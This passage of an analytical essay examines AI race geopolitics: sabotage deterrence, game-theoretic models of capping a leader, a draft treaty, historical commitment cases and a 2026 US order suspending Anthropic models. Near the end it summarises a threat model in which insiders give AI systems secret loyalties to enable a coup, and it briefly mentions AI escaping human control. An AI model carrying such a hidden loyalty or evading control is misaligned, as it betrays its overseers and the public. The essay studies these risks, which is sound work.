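Binding offers made war less common, but only the declining player earned more from them. Its average rose from 10.2 tokens to 11.8, while the rising player's earnings did not increase. In 42% of the games with binding offers, the rising player offered less than the 11 tokens that should have been enough to prevent war, and in others it offered more than it needed to. Even when the offer was large enough, the declining player fought about 32% of the time. A binding commitment may therefore help the weaker side more than the leader who makes it, unless the leader can judge how much to offer.

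Letting the players chat raised the rising player's earnings to 6.4 tokens, even though nothing they wrote was binding. The stakes were small, with average pay of about $10, and the players were individuals, not governments. The rising player also committed to sharing tokens, whereas a cap would limit its power. The results are better evidence about which conditions make preventive war more likely than about how often governments would start one.

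### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals could stop an AI project through sabotage, without starting a war. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance, its rivals could degrade its model training with covert cyberattacks or physically damage its data centres. A state that expected this response would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. They believe that AI powers are already in this position.

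If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the leader already faces a limit, but it has to guess how far it can go before a rival acts, and the rival has to guess how far the leader has gone. A signed cap with inspections would give both sides the same limit to watch. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some steps in this direction, including clear warnings about how each side would escalate and more openness about what happens in data centres. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

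An attacker loses less through sabotage than through war, and in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, fighting was most common when it was cheap. But sabotage also achieves less. The victor in their game took everything, whereas a state could rebuild a data centre that had burned down. Sabotage would mainly delay the leader, so a rival might have to repeat it, and each attempt would risk retaliation.

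Critics doubt that the threat would hold anyone back. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. A side that could reach superintelligence before an attack might also be able to prevent it. The essay predicts that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, and it proposes mutual restraint instead. That paranoia is close to the danger Debs and Monteiro describe, in which uncertainty leads to attacks on mere suspicion.

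These objections also apply to a leader's choice. If a leader thinks it can get through the dangerous period quickly or in secret, fear of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry, which makes it more threatening. Fear will lead it to limit itself only if it expects rivals to notice a breakaway in time and be able to stop it.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would produce more growth. Both countries could gain from a deal to end the sabotage, but each would need to trust that the other had stopped.

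### How likely an attack is

The historical record is less alarming than the theory. Abbink and colleagues cite Graham Allison, who examined 16 modern cases of a rising power challenging a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. That proportion probably overstates the danger. Chadefaux points out that states often hold back before a rivalry becomes dangerous, and these cases rarely attract historians' attention. Statistical studies of many countries find only a weak link between power shifts and war. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson found in 2015 that an expected shift helps predict conflict, but their measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

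In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of a preventive war over advanced AI to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The greater danger may therefore be an attack by the leader, and a cap might need to forbid one. That ban would matter more to the leader's rivals than to the leader itself.

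Nuclear weapons also give rivals a reason not to attack. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme, despite being far richer and better armed. If AI doesn't change this, a nuclear-armed rival has much less to lose by falling behind, and so less reason to risk a war. Nuclear weapons limit what a leader could win, but they also reduce its need to make concessions to prevent an attack.

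Leaders' beliefs about AI could still make an attack more likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, reports a RAND finding that an attack is most likely if national leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail. AI company leaders who describe the technology as decisive may therefore be making an attack on their own projects more likely.

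### What a weak threat is worth to the leader

In the two-actor example, a 75% cap takes away 15 of the leader's expected 90 points. Suppose that the cap would remove the threat of sabotage completely, and that sabotage would otherwise set the leader back 40 points, to 50. The cap would then be worth signing only if the chance of sabotage were above 37.5%. If the threat were instead a war that would leave the leader with 10 points, the chance of war would have to be above about 19%. That threshold would fall to about 13% if the leader valued power on the square-root curve, which gives more weight to losing almost everything.

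If the chance of attack were only 5%, a leader that valued every point equally would give up at most 2 points to avoid the sabotage, or 4 to avoid the war. It would accept a cap of 88 in the first case or 86 in the second, but not 75.

The leader also has alternatives to a cap. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways of averting an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the attacker. A cap is a form of reassurance. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, but protection doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacks on it would achieve less and the United States could keep advancing. If hardened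 and duplicated data centres cut the chance of attack from 5% to 1%, the leader would give up less than one further point of power to remove the remaining risk.

A small concession might not remove the risk of attack. A cap of 86 or 88 would leave the rival with 14 or 12 points instead of 10. If it was frightened enough to consider attacking with 10 points, it would probably still consider it with 14.

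## Why a leader will not accept a cap that binds it alone

A leader that limits itself to calm a frightened rival takes a new risk, because the rival might welcome the concession and then overtake the leader. The fear of being overtaken is a reason to refuse any cap that binds the leader alone, but also a reason to want one that binds everybody. Whether that fear leads it to refuse or support a cap depends on how likely it thinks its rivals are to comply, and on what it could gain by breaking the cap itself.

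### When staying capped pays

Suppose a leader and one rival have both signed a cap, and each must decide whether to comply before seeing what the other does. The table shows the leader's payoff in each case, and the rival faces the same payoffs. T, for temptation, is the value of racing ahead while the other side holds back.

| | Rival stays capped | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stays capped | 3 | 0 |
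| Leader races | T | 1 |

Let p be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will comply. Staying capped is then worth 3p to the leader, and racing is worth T·p + (1 − p). Staying capped is better if

p·(4 − T) > 1

If T is 2, the leader should stay capped when it puts the chance of the rival's compliance above 0.5. If T is 2.5, the chance has to exceed two thirds. If T is 4, the leader never stays capped, because even if it were certain that the rival would comply, it would get 4 by racing and only 3 by staying capped.

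The game with a T of 4 is a prisoner's dilemma. When T is below 3, it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to comply as long as it expects the other to. Good inspectors may then be enough, because they make the leader surer that its rival is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to punish a breach, for instance with a penalty that cuts T from 4 to 2.5. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the usual case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that premise.

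### What winning alone is worth

T depends on how much a lone winner gains and on how likely the race is to end in a disaster for everyone, such as a major war or an AI system that escapes human control. Suppose a side racing alone wins all power unless there is a disaster, and a disaster is as bad for it as having no power. The next table uses the value curves from the discussion of insurance to show how high the chance of disaster must be before that side would rather share power under a cap than race alone.

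| How a side values power | It keeps 75% under the cap | It keeps 50% | It keeps 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its share | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Square root of its share | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| Forethought's logarithmic curve | 3% | 8% | 15% |

If a leader would keep 75% of all power under a cap and cares little about the rest, a small perceived risk of disaster is enough for it to accept the cap. A leader that values every percentage point of power equally would need to see a risk of one in four. This threshold, T, is also lower if the leader doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear-armed state, because it would then expect less than total power from winning alone.

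### What a leader does as its lead grows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which the risk of disaster depends on how the teams behave. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

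If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to full safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.3, so the second team doesn't try to win. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

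In this model, capping only the leader is dangerous. Cutting its lead from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 40%. A cap on both sides could reduce the danger, because guaranteeing the loser a share of power makes losing less bad, which amounts to lower enmity. If enmity fell to 0.3, a lead of 0.3 would be enough for full safety. But the model assumes that a leader uses its lead to take precautions, and real leaders may use it to get further ahead.

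*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a state can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands it better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close cuts corners to try to win, which can push the leader to take more risk too. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard draws level. Narrowing a large lead over a hostile rival without closing it could therefore produce the most dangerous race.

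*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought higher immediate rewards, but it built up a private risk. The results suggested that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and not just from a taste for risk.

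In a more recent model, a leader can stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities outrun safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they hold back even without an agreement, because a disaster would end their profits. In between, racing and holding back can both be stable, as in a trust dilemma. When the firms do hold back, a firm with a clear lead lets its capabilities get a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up.

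Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. If racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 5%, both firms would do better by slowing to the pace of the research, although each might still be tempted to race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

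### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make racing unwise. These assumptions, which they accept, are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this.

1. Rivals might launch a preventive attack on the project. The leader could avoid this if rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. Or rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
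2. A system able to defeat every other army would also threaten its own state if it escaped control. To give a decisive advantage, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which is when control would be hardest.
3. The few people in charge of the system would gain the same overwhelming power at home, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

A state with an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still work. The numbers are only illustrative,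 however, and the argument can guide governments only if they share this view of the dangers.

People who want the United States to keep its lead can grant that racing is dangerous and still refuse a cap, because they are comparing that danger with the danger of China racing alone. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese success would be as bad for Washington as a loss of control, racing carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk. A government concerned with its own survival would race. It would prefer an agreement only if the agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

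A long lead might also give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Katzke and Futerman reply that a comfortable lead gives rivals a reason to attack, while a close race leaves no time to spare. This argument is weaker if nuclear weapons make an attack unlikely, as the evidence on preventive war suggests. But the American lead over China is only about seven months, which leaves little time for caution. Keeping the lead is therefore a good reason to refuse a cap that China could secretly ignore, but a poor reason to refuse one that inspectors could check.

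### The same ceiling affects each side differently

A cap can formally apply to both sides but restrict only one. In the two-actor example, a ceiling of 75 takes 15 points from the leader and none from the rival. The rival's promise to stay under the ceiling is valuable to the leader only if the rival might one day pass 75, so a leader confident that it won't may see the shared cap as a cap on itself alone.

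A leader will want any cap on itself to come with immediate restrictions on its rival, such as inspections or a ban on sabotage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leading are high, it can work only for some sizes of gap between the two.

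The weaker side may also be more tempted to cheat. On the square-root curve, a leader that keeps 75% under the cap prefers sharing to racing alone if the risk of disaster is above 13%. A rival that keeps 25% prefers sharing only if the risk exceeds 50%. A leader that understands this will be less confident that the rival will comply. An equal split would lower the rival's threshold to 29%, so offering the rival more could make the leader safer.

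Inspection is also likely to harm the leader more, because it can expose military secrets and a leader usually has more secrets worth stealing. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, found that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that a project to build superintelligence would stand out from ordinary AI work, so inspectors could check it without seeing much else. Such a project may stand out less if developers learn to train powerful systems on scattered or smaller groups of chips.

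### Rivals outside the deal

A deal between the two front-runners does not protect them from a third party close behind. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most had no realistic chance of leading, but the leader has to worry about every developer that has one.

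Suppose T is 2 and a single cheat is enough to leave the leader behind. If ten other developers each have an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 60%, so the leader stays capped. With 14 developers it is 49%, so the leader races. More competitors also make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% if teams know each other's capabilities, capabilities vary between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5.

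In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody made other countries comply, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

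The draft treaty therefore aims to cover the whole world. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly below the scale of many recent models, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. The treaty sets an absolute limit on AI development rather than capping anyone's share of power, but it raises the same fear of being bound alone. Countries that join could get access to AI infrastructure, while those that stay out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions.

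The limit would weaken over time if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a permitted training run three years from now could match one that needs 27 times as much computing today. The draft therefore also restricts research.

### Starting together and leaving early

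A leader can avoid being capped alone at the start by signing a treaty that takes effect only after the rival and other named states have joined and inspectors have counted their chips. If one of them stayed out, the leader would not be bound, but that state could block the whole treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because some of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

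The leader also needs a way to respond if a rival joins and then cheats. Suppose T is 4, inspectors would detect a breach halfway through the race, and the compliant side would then leave the treaty and race too. The side that cheated would get 4 for half the race and 1 for the other half, or 2.5 on average. The side that complied would get 0 and then 1, or 0.5 on average. The leader should then comply if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to comply. Without inspection and a right to leave, it would never comply. These two provisions can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but only if the side that was cheated can still catch up.

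Under the MIRI draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. This would stop a leader from leaving to race ahead, but it would do little to reassure a state that left because its rival had cheated. The draft instead allows members to respond to cheating with force. If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, any member may use sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort, and the other members agree not to retaliate for measured action. A leader would have to decide whether it could use that right against a nuclear-armed China.

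The inspection rules have a similar weakness. The United States and China would be the first two members of the council that runs the treaty, which can order a surprise inspection only if all its members agree. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. The veto is less damaging because each country would also use its own intelligence to check the other, and the draft protects whistleblowers.

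Scher and colleagues suggest further safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, so that a state could respond to cheating without bombing. They also propose starting gradually, with the two countries first exchanging information and testing inspection methods, and only later accepting limits. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

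### Where governments stand

Company leaders have come closer than governments to asking for limits on everybody. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Earlier that year, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause even if its competitors did not, which fits a leader that will slow down only if others do.

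The United States and China agreed later that month to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for discussing serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The agreement resembles the early steps in MIRI's gradual plan, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

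In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American broadcaster VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement covers how the two countries use AI, not how powerful their AI may become, so the leader gives up little by accepting it. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a human had really made a decision.

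Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology. The reported outcomes of the two meetings include no Chinese commitment to slow down either, and Bessent said China was building up its own chip industry.

Both governments have therefore accepted talks, an emergency channel and, by Bessent's account, a rule about human involvement in war. They have not accepted inspections, a slower pace or a ceiling on AI. The closest thing to a cap is Washington's restriction on China's access to advanced AI chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened that restriction, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

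## How a leader gains trust and legitimacy by limiting itself

Washington can't keep advanced chips from China without help from other countries. The most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and the machines that print their circuits come from the Netherlands. A leader in AI also needs engineers, many of whom are foreign, as well as customers abroad and voters at home who will tolerate new taxes and power plants. All of these countries and people have to consider how the leader will treat them once it no longer needs their help. If they expect it to exploit them, they will hold back, ask for more in return or help a competitor. A leader that is unable to exploit them can therefore get more help on better terms.

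In the two-actor example, the leader expects 90 points without a cap and 75 with one. If everyone who distrusts an uncapped leader would stop helping it, and more than a sixth of the 90 points depends on their help, the leader would do better to sign the cap.

### A ruler whose supporters can depose him

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who recruits captains to fight a rival for control of an island. He promises each captain an income for as long as he rules. After the victory he would rather keep the money, and no court can make him pay. New challengers appear at random, so he will need captains again, but only occasionally.

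In Myerson's worked example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and a battle costs each captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain will fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year. The captains therefore take 75 of the 90 and the ruler keeps 15. Allowing for future battles and discounting future income by 5% a year, his position is worth 100 to him. If he stops paying, and the captains can only refuse to fight the next challenger, he keeps all 90 until that challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat, and because the captains can foresee this, none of them fights for him in the first place.

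If the captains can depose a leader as soon as he cheats one of them, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays them. Just before the first battle, his bid for power is worth 50 to him if his captains could later depose him and nothing if they could not. The table shows, for the same example, how strong a rival can be before a leader can no longer recruit anyone.

| What happens if the ruler cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit |
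|---|---|
| Only that captain leaves him | About 12 captains |
| All his captains refuse to fight the next challenger | About 16 captains |
| All his captains depose him at once | About 38 captains |

Leaders who compete this way end up with 30 captains each, so only a ruler whose captains can depose him has any chance. The captains must also be able to find out when he cheats one of them. Myerson thinks this is one use of a royal court, where the other courtiers can see that someone is missing and take it as a warning.

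An AI company's best engineers are in a similar position. They are paid every month, but they have to trust the company's promises about how it will use the finished system. Staff can badly harm a company by resigning together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, but they can't take a finished system away from it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that foreign researchers may become nervous about helping to build AGI if doing so would leave the United States wholly dominant, and that the best American researchers may be reluctant to work on a government project. It predicts that international oversight would make both groups easier to recruit.

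Dictators often set up councils and parties that look like Myerson's court. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that such institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and so the means to challenge him. An AI developer's advisory board would fail that test if it had no say over the company's money, computers or chief executive.

### A king who could borrow

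Lenders also have to worry that a ruler won't repay them. In 1617 James I of England borrowed nearly £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. When the loan came due he paid only the interest, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. By the 1680s the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at rates between 6% and 30%, while Holland was borrowing £5 million for long periods at 4%.

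In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and William and Mary took the throne under new rules. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that these rules made the Crown's promises credible. The king could no longer raise taxes, change the terms of a loan or dismiss judges on his own. Parliament began to set aside a particular tax to cover the interest on each new long-term loan. Wealthy lenders had representatives in Parliament, so the government could no longer default without the consent of the people it would hurt. Parliament's side had also removed two kings within 40 years, so the next one had reason to obey the rules.

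Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to about 6% in 1697 and 3% in 1731. William borrowed to fight a war against France on a scale that James's credit could not have supported. He benefited from the limits but had not proposed them. North and Weingast stress that Parliament's side forced such changes on the Crown, often violently. The episode is therefore better evidence that a ruler can benefit from limits than that a ruler will choose them.

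Later economic historians doubt that the new rules explain the cheaper loans. Sussman (2022, *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*) used the account books of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to trace the interest it paid between 1638 and 1683. London rates fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century, in step with Amsterdam's and before the revolution of 1688. Sussman also cites his earlier work with Yishay Yafeh, which found that interest rates rose for more than three decades after the revolution, and a 1996 study in which Gregory Clark found no significant effect on the return to capital. The low rates of the 1730s may owe more to a fall in interest rates across Europe than to Parliament.

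Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the importance of 1688 on different grounds. He thinks the Stuart kings' main problem was that Parliament didn't trust them to respect its rights, so it granted them little tax revenue. James II received most of his revenue for life. Parliament gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox estimates that Parliament could stop about £2.2 million of William's £2.9 million yearly income within a year. Discounted at 10% for the delay, that threat was worth £2 million, or 69% of William's income, compared with 7% of James's.

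With that hold over the king, Parliament could safely grant him more money. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, then more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. War accounts for part of the rise, but Charles II had fought the Dutch twice without a comparable increase. Cox's evidence is more convincing than the evidence from interest rates, because taxes jumped right after the revolution, whereas rates were already falling before it. It also suggests that William's promises were believable because Parliament could punish him every year, whatever the settlement's documents said.

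Investors in American state bonds also seem to have rewarded limits, though modestly. The economist Beach found that a state's bond prices rose by 2% on average after the state added new limits to its constitution following a debt crisis. The gain was largest for states that had defaulted, which had the most trust to win back.

A government that set out to build AGI would also need a lot of money from people who might fear the result. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and thinks it could be politically difficult to put that much into a single project. Legislators might approve the money more readily if they released it a year at a time and could cut it off.

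### What a victorious state gives its allies

States that win major wars face this choice on a larger scale. In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A victor can dominate weaker states, but it must then keep holding them down as its lead shrinks. Ikenberry argues that it can do better by joining them in institutions that limit its power. The weaker states get a voice and some protection against domination or abandonment. In return, they accept an order that suits the victor and may outlast its lead. If a leader with 90 points had to use 20 of them to guard against resentful neighbours, it would have 70 left, so it would be better off with 75 points that its neighbours accepted.

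The United States made this kind of bargain after 1945, through NATO and the international financial institutions agreed on at Bretton Woods. Ikenberry thinks such bargains are easier for democracies to make, because foreign governments can see how a democracy reaches decisions and can lobby it.

Randall Schweller, in a review essay published the same year, doubted that institutions could bind a state strong enough to ignore them. He thought the Soviet threat better explained why Western countries cooperated under American leadership. John Mearsheimer had already argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states. The critics can point out that President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold in 1971 without consulting the allies whose currencies were tied to the dollar, and that the United States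 invaded Iraq in 2003 without the approval of the UN Security Council. Ikenberry can reply that NATO outlived the Soviet Union and that America's allies did not arm themselves against it. The institutions probably made it harder, though never impossible, for Washington to act alone.

For an AI leader, the closest equivalent is a coalition with the countries that supply its chips. Forethought's proposed project would begin with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which all matter to chip production. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

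According to Forethought, the allies could press Washington to accept this by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or stop their citizens from working on it. Forethought admits that many of these threats are far from likely today. It expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe AGI is close and they could lose everything.

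### Why a monopolist might license a competitor

A company that dominates its market can have the same problem with its customers. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini, 1988) explains why such a company may want to create a competitor.

Suppose a manufacturer would have to spend 30 to redesign its product around a new chip, and the chip would then be worth 100 to it. Once the manufacturer has spent the 30, the chip's maker can charge it 100. The manufacturer would lose 30, so it never starts, and the maker sells nothing. If the maker licenses the design to a competitor and competition will hold the price down to 60, the manufacturer gains 10 and goes ahead. The maker loses some sales to the competitor but still sells more than it would have without the license. A contract that fixed the price might achieve the same thing, but it would be harder to write one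 that also covered quality, delivery and support.

Intel licensed its early processors to other manufacturers, partly because IBM wanted a second supplier for its personal computer. When Intel released the 386 processor in 1985, it refused to license the design to AMD, previously one of its main second suppliers. By then, customers had so much software written for Intel's chips that they could hardly switch to another kind.

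A foreign bank or hospital that reorganises its work around an American AI model takes a risk, because the developer may raise the price or withdraw the model after the customer has retrained its staff and rewritten its software. The customer would be safer if it could get the same model from another supplier. Open-weight models are a partial substitute, because a customer can keep its own copy. A customer that lost access to the best closed model could switch to an open-weight one and fall only about four months behind, though it would still have to pay for the switch.

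Two American suppliers of the same model would protect a foreign customer from a greedy developer, but not from the US government, which could give both the same order.

### The week Washington switched off two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. It reserved Mythos 5 itself for vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping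 US Order* (2026).

The government cited national security. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and called the order a misunderstanding. Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, adds that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and didn't think it justified withdrawing a commercial product.

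European politicians talked more about their dependence on the United States than about the flaw. mitk.am's *Զարթոնքի կոչ* (2026), an Armenian version of a Euronews report, collects their reactions. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country which relies on others for its technology can be switched off overnight. British MP Al Carns said researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had been trying out the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted his access back and urged the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report.

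The suspension also frustrated customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries, which were counting on such models to find and fix weaknesses in software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that researchers disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought it could not compete with the United States on models of this class, and proposed that it secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind, and that Europe lacked the large data centres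 and power generation it would need.

These statements came within days of the order and don't show that many customers left. If Röttger and Geiping are right, most had nowhere equally good to go. This weakens the leader's reason to accept a cap, since customers who cannot leave have little to offer in exchange. But some of the calls for European models, chips and data centres may turn into spending. If they do, the United States will have encouraged competitors that it could have discouraged with a believable promise of access.

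A cap of 75% would not have prevented the suspension, because it limits how much power the leader holds but does not determine whom the leader serves. It would have made the suspension less frightening if the remaining 25% included enough chips, electricity and skilled people for others to run good models themselves. Foreign customers would probably also want a guarantee of access. Anthropic could not have given one that held against its own government, so the guarantee would have to come from Washington.

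### When a leader needs fewer people

The limits on the English king lasted because he kept needing Parliament's money. Intel needed the goodwill of other manufacturers for only a few years. An AI leader may also need the people it depends on only temporarily, because it is building a technology that could do their work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many other people to help, or at least not to resist. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The paper argues that AI could remove this check if it can replace soldiers, officials and engineers.

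"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or of a company could deploy AI workers and soldiers loyal to him alone, whereas human workers and soldiers would have divided loyalties. Someone inside a developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would remain when governments and armies adopted them. A few people could have sole access to far better AI than anyone else has, and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

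Myerson's model supports the same conclusion. If challengers came once in a thousand years instead of once in five, a ruler whose captains could only refuse to fight would have so little to fear from their refusal that he could not recruit a force against even two rival captains. Captains who can depose him remain useful however rare challengers are, but they lose that power if he has machines to fight for him.

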